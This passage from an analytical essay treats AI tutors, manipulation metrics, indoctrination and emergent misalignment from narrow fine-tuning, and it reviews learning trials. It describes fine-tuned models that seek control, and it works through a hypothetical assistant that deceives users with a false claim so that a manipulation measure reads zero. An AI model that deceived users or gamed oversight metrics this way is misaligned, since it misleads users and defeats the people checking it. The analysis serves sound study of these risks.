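| GPT-4o, flawed code, then 10,000 helpful answers | Near 0 | 0.41% |

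The result in the first row weakens the evidence from the original control. GPT-4.1 learned something harmful from the flawed code even though users had asked for it, but this appeared only in a classroom setting. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either setting. GPT-4o trained on the requested flawed code gave only 0.3% misaligned answers in the classroom setting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of openly available models in which the educational version produced less misalignment than the original flawed code, but more than no fine-tuning. Requesting the code for an educational purpose seems to reduce the harmful generalisation but not always prevent it.

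The mixed datasets also help answer a criticism of this research. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on purely narrow data is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless examples made the models look normal on ordinary questions but left much of the misalignment in place. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a dataset that was one-fifth poisonous fish recipes and four-fifths harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

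Nobody has yet established why such narrow lessons spread. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports one group's finding that models trained on different harmful datasets move towards a shared internal representation of misalignment. The group argues that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution for the network than behaving badly in one subject, and fits the training data better. This would be an inductive bias in the strict sense, since both solutions account for the flawed code. It could also explain why the change comes late, if continued training gradually moves a model towards the more stable solution.

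*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data. It also describes evidence that the lesson affects how a model misbehaves. Models trained on flawed code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave harmful recommendations. A single general tendency to behave badly would not by itself explain this difference.

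The model's state before the lesson matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they processed the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used the recordings to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after it. The training data alone were not enough to predict the result, just as the two marble learners formed different expectations from the same six bags.

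### What carries over from people to machines

The tests for withheld data and lasting bias apply to both machines and people, because none depends on whether the learner has experiences or understands what is happening to it.

It is harder to compare a machine's conclusions with what it would have concluded alone. A child has habits of thought before a teacher arrives, but a network with random weights reaches no useful conclusions, and a language model's habits all come from its developers' earlier choices. To measure the influence of fine-tuning, a judge must therefore use an earlier version of the model as the baseline. If the judge uses the finished model instead, the manipulation level can be zero even after harmful training. For example, a model fine-tuned on flawed code gives bad advice even when nobody hides part of the user's question from it.

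Mistakes can also be easier to reverse in a machine. A developer who saved a copy of the weights before a bad lesson can restore it, although this doesn't help people who have already followed the model's advice. Nobody can restore a pupil to an earlier state, so an experiment that is reasonable with a network may be unacceptable with a pupil.

The reason for objecting to manipulation may also differ when the learner is a machine. Çelikok and colleagues call manipulation particularly undesirable when the learner is human. We usually object on the person's behalf, because the teacher has bypassed their judgement. We object to manipulating a sine-curve network because it will make poor predictions for whoever uses it. A hidden bias in a language model can mislead many users who had no part in its training, and they have an interest in knowing about it whatever we think of the model itself.

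For Carroll and colleagues, consent distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. In the sine experiment, the designers set the learner's probability of accepting each task to 1, so its acceptance is not agreement. A language model can produce a sentence agreeing to further training, but whether this counts as consent depends on whether the model understands the proposal and has interests of its own, and people disagree about both. The sentence is also weak evidence of consent because developers can train a model to produce it.

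## Testing the learner without the teacher

Whether or not a learner agreed to the teaching, a judge can test what the learner can do on new tasks without the teacher. Çelikok and colleagues included such a measurement in their cost formula but could calculate it only for simulated users. With people, the result depends heavily on how the judge sets up the test.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a school tries out an AI tutor for fractions. Half the pupils, chosen at random, practise with the tutor and the other half practise from a textbook. The school then measures their scores in four ways:

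| What the school measures | Tutor group | Textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with the tutor or textbook | 80% | 50% |
| The same problems again, alone | 75% | 55% |
| New problems, alone, on the same day | 54% | 52% |
| New problems, alone, a month later | 42% | 46% |

Depending on the row it picks, the school could report that the tutor is 30 points better than the textbook or 4 points worse.

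Practice scores include whatever the tutor did for the pupils, so the pupils have to be tested without the tutor. Finished work is a poor guide to how much someone has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, points out that a programmer who uses AI instead of practising can produce the same AI-assisted work as one who uses it to practise better, although the two have acquired different amounts of skill. Large-scale records of AI use have a similar limitation. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), it is far easier to see in them that people are using the skills they have than that they are acquiring new ones.

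The judge also has to make sure the learner can no longer get help. A classroom exam with closed laptops does this much better than asking people at home not to use AI.

A test with new numbers in the same problems will catch pupils who have memorised the answers, but not those who use a shortcut that works on every problem of the same form. The user who always kept the first three variables in a house-price file would pass a test on any number of files with the columns in that order. Some test problems should therefore be ones where the likely shortcuts give a wrong answer.

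A comparison group shows how much the learners would have improved without the tutor. If the tutor group had started at 40%, its 54% on new problems would look like a success, even though the textbook group did almost as well. Comparison with an untaught group shows whether the tutor achieved anything, but the comparison group has to practise from books to show whether the tutor was better than books. Random assignment matters because keener pupils may otherwise mostly choose the same method.

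Waiting before the test avoids counting what pupils will soon forget. It also avoids underestimating what they learned, since people who have just lost a tool may do badly for a few minutes because they are annoyed or out of practice. If possible, a judge should test both immediately and some weeks later.

A blank answer may mean that a pupil couldn't solve the problem or didn't try. To help distinguish the two, the judge can provide a "skip" button, tell pupils that wrong answers carry no penalty, and count how often they skip.

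### Nearly a thousand students in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tutors in about fifty classes, grades 9 to 11, at a Turkish high school. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in which a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

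The classes differed only in how they practised. The control classes had their notes and textbook. A second group also had a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to help the student solve the problem. A third group had the same window, but the instructions told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution. These instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

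An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average control score and the estimated effect of each tutor. Adding them together gives these scores out of 100:

| How the students practised | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students using plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control classes, and those given hints scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the controls, and the group given hints scored about the same.

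Bastani and colleagues think students used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch", copying its answers without working through the problems. They also considered whether GPT-4's mistakes had misled the students. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors in most of the remaining cases.

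Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that students did especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where GPT-4 often used a wrong method, as they should have if they had been learning those methods. They also reasoned that students who read the solutions would catch arithmetic errors more easily than errors of method, because they knew arithmetic fairly well. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that the students were simply copying. The most common message to plain GPT-4 in the chat logs was a request for the answer, which supports this explanation. Students had an incentive to copy because practice scores counted towards their final grades.

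The 17% loss is relative to students who practiced with a textbook, not to what the students with plain GPT-4 knew before the session. No group skipped the practice for comparison, so the students with plain GPT-4 may still have learned some mathematics from it.

The version of the tutor that gave hints avoided most of the loss, but this isn't evidence that it taught students more than a textbook would. Allowing for sampling error, its effect on exam scores could plausibly have been anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. A 36-point improvement in practice led to no measurable improvement in the exam. One possible reason is that the tutor could reveal the next step and told students whether their answers were correct, so they could finish a problem without being able to solve a similar one alone.

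We also can't attribute the difference between the two tutors to hints alone, because the version with hints also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes. The exam came in the same session and its problems closely resembled the practice ones, so we can learn little from the trial about what students remembered later or could apply elsewhere.

The students were poor judges of their own learning. Those who had used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less than the controls, and those who had received hints thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Asking students only how much the tutor helped would have led to the wrong conclusion about both groups.

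### Adults who could get answers on request

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers learning to use an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers and had 35 minutes to write two features using a Python library called Trio. The researchers randomly chose who had an AI assistant, which could produce the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

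The group with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the group that wrote the code by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group had finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. The overall gap of 17 percentage points, or about 0.74 standard deviations, is much larger than the 17% difference in the Turkish trial, which was only 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

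The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so the comparison can't show that how they used AI caused the higher scores. The 12 people who used the assistant in the three highest-scoring ways averaged about 69%, close to the average for everyone who worked without it.

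In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people kept trying. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 adults in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

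The second experiment repeated the first with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. These are the results for the final three problems, after the AI had gone:

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
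| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one between 10% and 7%. In the first experiment, people giving up on problems may account for some of the gap but not all of it. Counting only the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 71% and the control group about 83%, a gap of 12 points instead of 17. This estimate is rough, because some people may have skipped problems they would have got wrong anyway.

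The first experiment also has a flaw that shows why a judge should decide whom to exclude before the teaching starts. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants in the AI group could get correct answers from the assistant. The remaining control group was therefore probably stronger. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on the pretest, which removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap was only 6 points.

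At the end of that experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 12% who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, far more than the 77% solved by the control group, which also worked without AI. People who choose to work alone evidently differ from the average participant, although the short test beforehand had shown no significant difference. The people who chose hints may differ too, so their higher score doesn't establish that asking for hints protected them.

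The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. By contrast, *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) found no systematic relationship between how often students said they used AI, or how they used it, and their results on tests without it. Students in an ordinary course also have lectures and other ways to learn, so the effect of AI may be smaller there or harder to detect.

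### AI help that improved unaided results

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a more positive result. In its trial, 274 people practised mathematics in four subject areas with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains averaged 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% without help. Gains were smaller with the human tutors' help than with ChatGPT's, but that difference could have been due to chance.

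The comparison group had no help, so the trial shows that ChatGPT's explanations were better than nothing. Students in the Turkish control classes had a textbook, which is harder to beat.

Chung and colleagues' trial, which compared individually planned Python exercises with a fixed sequence, offers stronger evidence in some respects. The course, in Taipei, lasted five months, so the final exam was closer to a delayed test because students had learned some of the material months earlier. The students with individually planned exercises seem to have done better because they engaged more with their practice.

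Both groups used a chatbot that was instructed to avoid giving answers until a student had shown substantial effort. Students also had to solve each problem before moving on. These rules may have helped, but we can't tell from the trial because both groups had them. We also can't tell whether students would have learned less without a chatbot.

According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, students new to Python benefited more, while those with experience did just as well with the fixed sequence. All the students were volunteers, and the analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 who took part. The researchers excluded those who dropped out, among others, but found no significant difference in dropout between the two groups.

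### Answers, hints and gradual withdrawal

People can still learn when they are given answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. The control group therefore saw plenty of answers, but only after trying the problems themselves, while people with the assistant could get the answer first. This suggests that answers do harm when they replace the learner's own attempt, although the experiments did not test the effect of timing separately.

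The evidence on hints is fairly consistent. Students who received hints in the Turkish trial, people who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and developers who asked only about concepts all scored within about two points of the people who worked without AI. So learners who get hints seem to avoid the loss but gain little, at least on a test taken straight afterwards. Only the Turkish trial assigned people to hints at random.

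A human teacher can also withdraw help gradually, for example by working through one problem in full, leaving out the last step of the next, and eventually giving only the question. None of these trials tested gradual withdrawal. The Turkish tutor did the reverse within each problem, giving very little help at first and more if the student still struggled. Liu and colleagues' assistant gave full help until it was removed.

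Gradual withdrawal might matter most for persistence. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people start to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder. If so, people who lose the help gradually would have time to adjust. Some of the harm from sudden removal might also disappear without further teaching. Researchers could test this by withdrawing help suddenly from one group and gradually from another, then assessing both groups on the same day and again a few weeks later.

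### Control over data and independent ability

The plain GPT-4 tutor hid nothing relevant from its students. They had the whole problem, could ask whatever they liked, and usually got a full solution, but they did worse alone than students who had worked from a textbook. Chung and colleagues' system chose which exercises each student saw, and its students did better alone. A judge therefore has to ask separately whether the teacher controlled what the learner saw and whether the learner can now manage without the teacher.

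| | The learner does no better, or worse, alone | The learner does better alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The teacher hides nothing relevant** | Plain GPT-4 gives students full solutions, and they score 17% lower on the exam than students with a textbook | An assistant explains collinearity and shows all five house-price variables, and the user chooses well from the next file |
| **The teacher selects what the learner sees** | An assistant shows only one of three near-identical area figures and explains nothing, and the user goes wrong on the next file | A system picks Python exercises to suit each student, and they score higher on the final exam than students with a fixed sequence |

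"Better" and "worse" in the table depend on a comparison. The fixed sequence in Taipei was also selected, in advance and for everyone, so the trial compares two ways of selecting exercises. It doesn't show that students would have done worse if they had chosen their own.

The manipulation level does not distinguish between the rows of the table. Suppose a student would get 12 on a problem when working alone, but copies the correct answer, 17, from the tutor. The level is above zero because the student's answer differs from their unaided one, even though the tutor hid nothing. It would be zero only if the judge counted the tutor's answer as part of the data and the student would have copied it from there too. A level above zero shows that the answer came from the tutor's influence, but the judge still has to find out whether the tutor influenced the student by hiding data.

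A good result alone does not excuse withholding information. A history teacher might train pupils to analyse sources very well while leaving out every source that embarrasses the school's founders. The pupils would analyse most new documents better than before but still have a false picture of the founders.

### What an unaided test misses

Learners will often have the tool when they need it, so testing them without it may reveal little about how well they will do their jobs. Testing bookkeepers without a calculator would have the same problem. But people who always have an AI assistant still need to notice when it is wrong, as plain GPT-4 was about half the time in Turkey. Shen and Tamkin's participants fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would need to check AI-written code. A judge can test this skill directly by giving learners a mixture of correct and faulty answers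 and asking which they would accept.

A test can also leave out the same cases that the teacher left out. The marble learner, for example, has seen only matching pairs and now expects every bag to hold one colour, although each marble's colour is as random as a coin toss. If the person who discarded the mixed pairs during teaching also discards them from the test, the learner will predict the second marble correctly every time. With pairs drawn fairly from new bags, it would be right only half the time. Someone other than the teacher should therefore choose the test tasks, from the full range that the learner will face.

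Even with well-chosen tasks, somebody has to decide which answers are correct. Suppose a statistics teacher sincerely believes that every variable that correlates strongly with price belongs in the model, and teaches a user to include them all. A month after the lesson, the user works alone on ten new files and skips none. All ten models match the teacher's answer key, and a comparison group does much worse on it. The user has passed an unaided test with all the precautions above and, in Çelikok and colleagues' terms, is enlightened toward the teacher's target on every file.

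But the teacher's rule is wrong, because the duplicates make the weights meaningless. Checking the models' predictions against real sale prices would probably not reveal the problem, since near-copies of a variable hardly affect predictions. A judge could reveal it by splitting each file in half and fitting the same variables to both halves, because the weights on the near-identical area figures might differ greatly between the halves. However, the judge would need some reason to doubt the answer key before thinking to try this.

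## Judging the target when the learner has come to agree with the teacher

The statistics teacher with the wrong rule hid nothing, and the user who learned the rule now believes it. If a judge asked whether the lesson was manipulative, the user would say no, and could truthfully add that they build the same models when the teacher is away. Until now, the judge has measured a teacher's influence against the learner's own conclusions, but after a lesson like this one, the teacher has influenced those conclusions too.

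### Before or after the lesson

The manipulation level depends on which internal state the judge assumes for the learner working alone, and Definition 1 doesn't specify one. The judge could use the learner's state before the lesson, $z_0$, or after it, $z_T$:

$$M_{\text{before}} = d\big(\text{Alg}_{z_0}(D),\,\theta_T\big), \qquad M_{\text{after}} = d\big(\text{Alg}_{z_T}(D),\,\theta_T\big).$$

The choice matters only once a lesson changes the user's biases, since merely hiding columns leaves them the same. In the table, the five digits again stand for age, distance from the station and three near-identical area figures, and the best model is 11100.

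| Lesson | Resulting model | $M_{\text{before}}$ | $M_{\text{after}}$ | Distance from best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant hides two area figures from a naive user | 11100 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The assistant explains collinearity to a naive user and shows everything | 11100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant shows everything to a user who understands collinearity, but persuades them to include every variable that correlates with price | 11111 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

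Judged by the learner's original biases, explaining collinearity gets the same level as hiding the columns. The same would happen in any subject, because a lesson that changes what someone concludes from the data moves them away from what they would have concluded before, and only a lesson that left their conclusion unchanged would score zero.

If the score is computed with the learner's final biases, the honest explanation scores zero, but so does the lesson that made a competent user worse. A teacher who can bias a learner toward any conclusion, and then lets the learner reach it from the full dataset, will always score zero.

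Reporting both numbers helps a little. If the levels are 2 and 2, the teacher probably got the result by controlling the data; if they are 2 and 0, the teacher probably changed the learner's biases. But good and bad changes of bias produce the same pair of numbers. Only the distance from the best model distinguishes them, and calculating that distance requires knowing the best model.

Çelikok and colleagues assume that the teacher has better inductive biases than the learner and can therefore identify a better model, and they define the target as "objectively good (or optimal)". This is reasonable in their simulations, because they generated the data and knew which variables were independent. Outside a simulation, the statistics teacher would sincerely claim to meet the same condition.

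### A teacher who disguises the target

Both versions of the paper end with a warning about this, which the 2020 version explains more fully. In that version, Çelikok and colleagues observe that every internal state has its own non-manipulative model, the one a learner in that state would infer alone. Even if they could detect a naive manipulator who forces a model on the learner by selecting data, they would have no guarantee against one who would "partially educate" the learner and adapt the target to appear non-manipulative. The 2023 version repeats the warning about an adapted target but leaves out the partial education and why the trick works.

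They give no example, but the house-price assistant could do it like this. A property firm supplies the assistant, and most of the firm's houses are far from a station, so the firm would like its users' models to ignore distance. If the assistant simply hid the distance column, the manipulation level would be above zero even with the final biases.

So the assistant explains collinearity correctly and well. It then adds that distance from the station is just another measure of a house's age, because towns grew outwards from their stations. The claim is false in this file, since age and distance are independent. The user believes it, drops distance along with two of the area figures, and builds the model 10100. They would now build the same model on their own from all five columns, so the level measured with their final biases is zero.

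The lesson also did the user some good. Their model has one error, while a naive user's has two. The benefit is larger on later files that don't include distance. If each file has three near-copies of one variable and only one file in ten includes distance, the user will average 0.1 errors per file, compared with 2 for a naive user. The user would get an excellent score on an unaided test, because nearly all of the score comes from the true part of the lesson.

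The firm may originally have wanted more, such as a model containing only the seller's area figure. If no explanation would make the user believe in that model, the assistant can look through the models that the user could come to believe in:

- If the assistant explains nothing, the user builds 11111.
- If it explains collinearity honestly, the user builds 11100.
- If it adds the false claim about stations, the user builds 10100.

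All three have a final level of zero. The assistant picks the one that suits the firm best and declares it the target. If a judge then uses that target in the cost formula, the assistant seems to have helped with the present task and prepared the user for later ones.

### What the definition keeps of Kant

The 2020 version already calls a learner who needs no teacher "enlightened", but only the 2023 version credits Kant's definition of enlightenment as the inspiration. The formal definition keeps Kant's idea that an enlightened person can manage without someone else's guidance. It leaves out several other parts of his essay, some of which would help a judge with the disguised target.

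Kant did not say what an enlightened person should conclude. Someone who starts to think independently may well disagree with the people who used to guide them. Under Definition 2, a learner is enlightened toward a particular model, which the teacher can pick. The property firm's user is therefore enlightened toward the firm's model.

Kant also cared how people reach their conclusions. He described fixed rules and formulas as shackles that keep people immature, so a person could follow such a rule without a guardian and still not think for themselves. Definition 2 compares only the models, so the user who always keeps the first three variables counts as enlightened for any file where that rule happens to work.

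The cause of the problem also differs. Kant thought people had enough understanding, and blamed their immaturity mainly on a lack of courage and resolve to use it. The naive regression user lacks a concept, which courage would not supply. A user who understands collinearity but defers to the assistant out of habit is closer to the person Kant had in mind.

One of Kant's examples is directly relevant to the disguised target. He asked whether clergy could swear to keep a creed unchanged forever, and so remain guardians over their congregations. He answered that such an agreement would be void, because no generation may prevent later ones from extending their knowledge and correcting errors. Definition 2 has no equivalent condition. It covers one dataset at one time, so a learner can be enlightened toward a model and still be unable to give it up when better evidence arrives.

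### Four accounts of indoctrination

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when teaching becomes indoctrination. Ranalli, in *Indoctrination*, divides the main theories into those based on what someone teaches, how they teach it, or what results. Another group is based on what the teacher intends.

On the content account, indoctrination means teaching an ideology, a set of connected values and rigid beliefs about how the world is or should be. In the 1960s, Antony Flew defended a version that restricted indoctrination to doctrines. The account correctly counts teaching pupils that Marxism is simply correct as indoctrination. But lessons on why democracy is just also promote an ideology, and most people would call them civic education. A defender could say that only false or unjustified ideologies count, but reasonable people disagree about which those are. The account also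 doesn't apply to the station claim, which is too small to be an ideology.

On the method account, which Ranalli attributes to John Kleinig and Michael Merry, teachers indoctrinate when they get students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally. A clear case is a compulsory class on the existence of God where students who raise doubts face a penalty. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena counter that flagrant indoctrinators often use a great deal of argument. They teach the standard case for the doctrine and rebuttals to the usual objections, and some of their students attend voluntarily. These students can discuss their beliefs fluently, but we would still be inclined to call them indoctrinated.

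In 1972 Ivan Snook defended an intention account of indoctrination, in which teachers indoctrinate if they intend pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. This explains why drilling pupils in multiplication tables can be harmless while drilling them in a party programme is not, even if the lessons look alike. The arithmetic teacher is happy for pupils to check the tables later. The account has difficulty with a teacher who grew up with a doctrine, thinks the evidence supports it, and expects pupils to see this for themselves. The pupils may still become unable to consider anything else, although the teacher never intended it.

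Ranalli defends an outcome account, and cites Joshua DiPaolo and Robert Simpson for another. On this view, teaching is indoctrination if it makes people dogmatic, so that they ignore or dismiss relevant challenges to their beliefs. This fits the Islamic State group's instructors, who taught recruits to ignore alternatives that the recruits had good reason to consider. A harder case is a pupil who learns that the Earth is round and won't listen to anyone who thinks it is flat, because the pupil seems dogmatic but there may be nothing wrong with the teaching. Ranalli accepts that some indoctrination may be harmless or even good.

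Whether the pupil is dogmatic depends largely on which challenges count as relevant. Some philosophers count a challenge as relevant only if it is objectively likely to be true, so the pupil can ignore the flat-Earth theory without being dogmatic. Others count it as relevant if the believer has good reason to think it likely to be true. On this view, a pupil who meets a clever flat-Earth argument and cannot answer it might have to take the theory seriously, although it is false.

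The accounts also differ in whether a judge would need to see the syllabus, the lessons, the teacher's plans or the learner's later behaviour. The statistics teacher who wants users to weigh evidence is innocent on Snook's account, even if the rule is wrong. The property firm's assistant is harder to classify, because it gave the user a reason that the user could have checked by calculating one correlation. On the outcome account, the verdict on the assistant depends on what the user does after seeing that correlation.

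### Beliefs that come before reasons

A common reply to the method account is that teachers of young children can't avoid bypassing reason. Children have to accept some principles of reasoning before they can weigh any arguments, including arguments for those principles. Education aims at beliefs that people hold rationally and with an open mind, but it has to start with some that they don't hold that way. Ranalli calls this the "paradox of indoctrination," citing C. J. B. Macmillan.

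The reply is correct but limited. No learner can generalise without some bias, so a learner's first biases can't come from their own assessment of reasons. If bypassing reason were always indoctrination, every child who learned that a statement and its opposite can't both be true would have been indoctrinated. The need for initial biases also makes $M_{\text{before}}$ almost useless for a very young child, who would reach no definite conclusion on most subjects even from the full evidence.

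But the reply excuses only the beliefs a child needs in order to start weighing reasons. A child needs to learn that evidence counts, that people can be mistaken, and how to compare two claims, but not that the school's founders were blameless. A judge can therefore ask whether an early belief helps the child evaluate other beliefs later, as well as the early belief itself. For example, a child who has learned that people can be mistaken can eventually use that belief to question the teacher who taught it.

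The learner's age also matters. Ranalli suggests that bypassing someone's reason is wrong because it is disrespectful, and that it is disrespectful when the person is able to evaluate the belief. A child who must take a rule on trust at four may deserve an explanation of it at fourteen.

The teacher of older pupils need not, however, stage a debate about everything. Ranalli gives the example of a history class that treats Holocaust denial as an informed position worth serious discussion. The pupils would get a false impression of the evidence, much as the policy makers did when a journalist reported one study for each side. Declining to stage a debate is therefore not in itself a sign of indoctrination. The teacher can still explain how historians know what happened, so that pupils have an answer when they meet a denier.

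### Comparing with change that would have happened anyway

One proposed fix is to compare the taught learner with the person they would have become without the teacher. Unlike $M_{\text{before}}$, this allows for changes that would have happened anyway.

In a study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues penalised a recommender for departing from users' initial tastes as well as from the random baseline. They called initial tastes a very crude baseline, because a system that only minimised the distance from them would act to keep users' tastes from changing.

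In their simulations, users' total engagement without the penalty was 7.49 when judged by the tastes they had at the time, but −0.08 when judged by the tastes they had started with. With the penalty, the figures were 5.28 and 6.21. The unpenalised recommender was therefore better by users' changed tastes, but worthless by their original ones. The researchers also point out that their method may penalise harmless changes, because nobody can list every acceptable way for a person to change.

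Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem more generally. They model a person whose way of evaluating outcomes can change, and ask which version of that person an AI system should try to satisfy. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob values being shown them at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values it at +100 each time. If the system does nothing, Bob returns to his original state.

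| Whose evaluation counts | What the best system does to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the end | Shows him conspiracies, even if it has only one step |
| Bob as he is at each step | Shows him conspiracies if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive |
| Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts uninterested, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
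| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone if he starts uninterested |
| Every possible Bob must find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing | Does nothing |

Counting only Bob's evaluation at the end has the same flaw as $M_{\text{after}}$, because a system can get a perfect score by changing Bob, whose evaluation determines the score. Counting only his evaluation at the start prevents this but treats his starting point as permanent. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist and later lost interest in conspiracy theories by chance, the system would draw him back to them.

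Even a system that serves a person's starting preferences may change them. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write and keeps him writing while he is miserable. A tutor could do the same by holding a student to the goal the student chose on the first day.

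If we judge teaching by comparing the learner with how they would have developed anyway, we give up on improving them beyond that point, although improvement is the purpose of a lesson. By this measure, a teacher has a very large influence on a child who would otherwise never have learned to read. We can also end up excusing a teacher whose message the learner would have heard anyway. In Nazi Germany, a pupil who missed one teacher's antisemitic lesson would probably have heard the same from another teacher or in the Hitler Youth, so that teacher's measured influence could be close to zero.

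Carroll and colleagues themselves proposed the requirement that every possible self must approve, partly because beneficial influence can be a system's whole purpose, as with educational assistants. The requirement protects people well but may permit hardly any influence. For example, the naive house-price user thinks 11111 is the better model, while the same user prefers 11100 after a good explanation, so explaining collinearity would fail the test. It would pass if both versions of the user cared only about finding out which variables matter and rated the explanation by that. The naive user might even ask beforehand to be corrected if wrong, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explicitly represent such a preference about how one's own preferences should change.

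Designers also can't avoid the problem by limiting how far ahead a system plans. If it takes ten steps to manipulate someone, a system that plans five steps ahead won't learn to do it, but it also won't learn to teach a concept that takes ten steps. Some harmful influence also works immediately. Clickbait, for instance, attracts users at once but makes them trust the recommendations less later, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

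The 2024 paper also shows why a better formula may not be enough. A different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob seem desirable. Bob could be a pupil who dislikes mathematical proofs until someone shows him enough of them, and then loves them. The values of −100 and +100 would stay the same, but many people would now want the system to go ahead. The two collinearity lessons with levels of 2 and 0 present the same difficulty, because a judge has to know some statistics as well as the learner's states to tell them apart.

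European law also considers what someone would otherwise have done. Article 5(1)(a), in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter II*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that this must be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but that nobody has to have intended to deceive. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* recommend a narrow interpretation because violations carry the highest fines,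 up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The manipulation level requires neither a deceptive technique nor harm, so an assistant that hides two columns to improve a regression has a level of 2 but is very unlikely to break this rule. A system that deceives people into significant harm could break it even if they now agree with the system and the final level is zero.

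### Asking the learner afterwards

Another possible fix is to ask the learner, some time after the lesson, whether they approve of how the teacher changed them. This respects the learner's judgement and gives credit for lessons that people resist at first but are later glad of.

Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice shows the weakness. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice eventually eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She approves of what the assistant did, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

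The property firm's user would approve too, with some reason, because they did learn about collinearity. Even high approval across a whole population is weak evidence. Adults raised in rival religions often approve of their own upbringing, although the religions' doctrines cannot all be true.

It helps to tell learners how the teacher influenced them before asking them about the target. If the house-price user finds out who supplied the assistant and what the firm had to gain, they may go back and check the claim about stations. This works only if the judge already knows about the firm's interest. It also fails if the teacher has prepared the learner for the disclosure, for example by warning that jealous competitors will spread stories about the firm.

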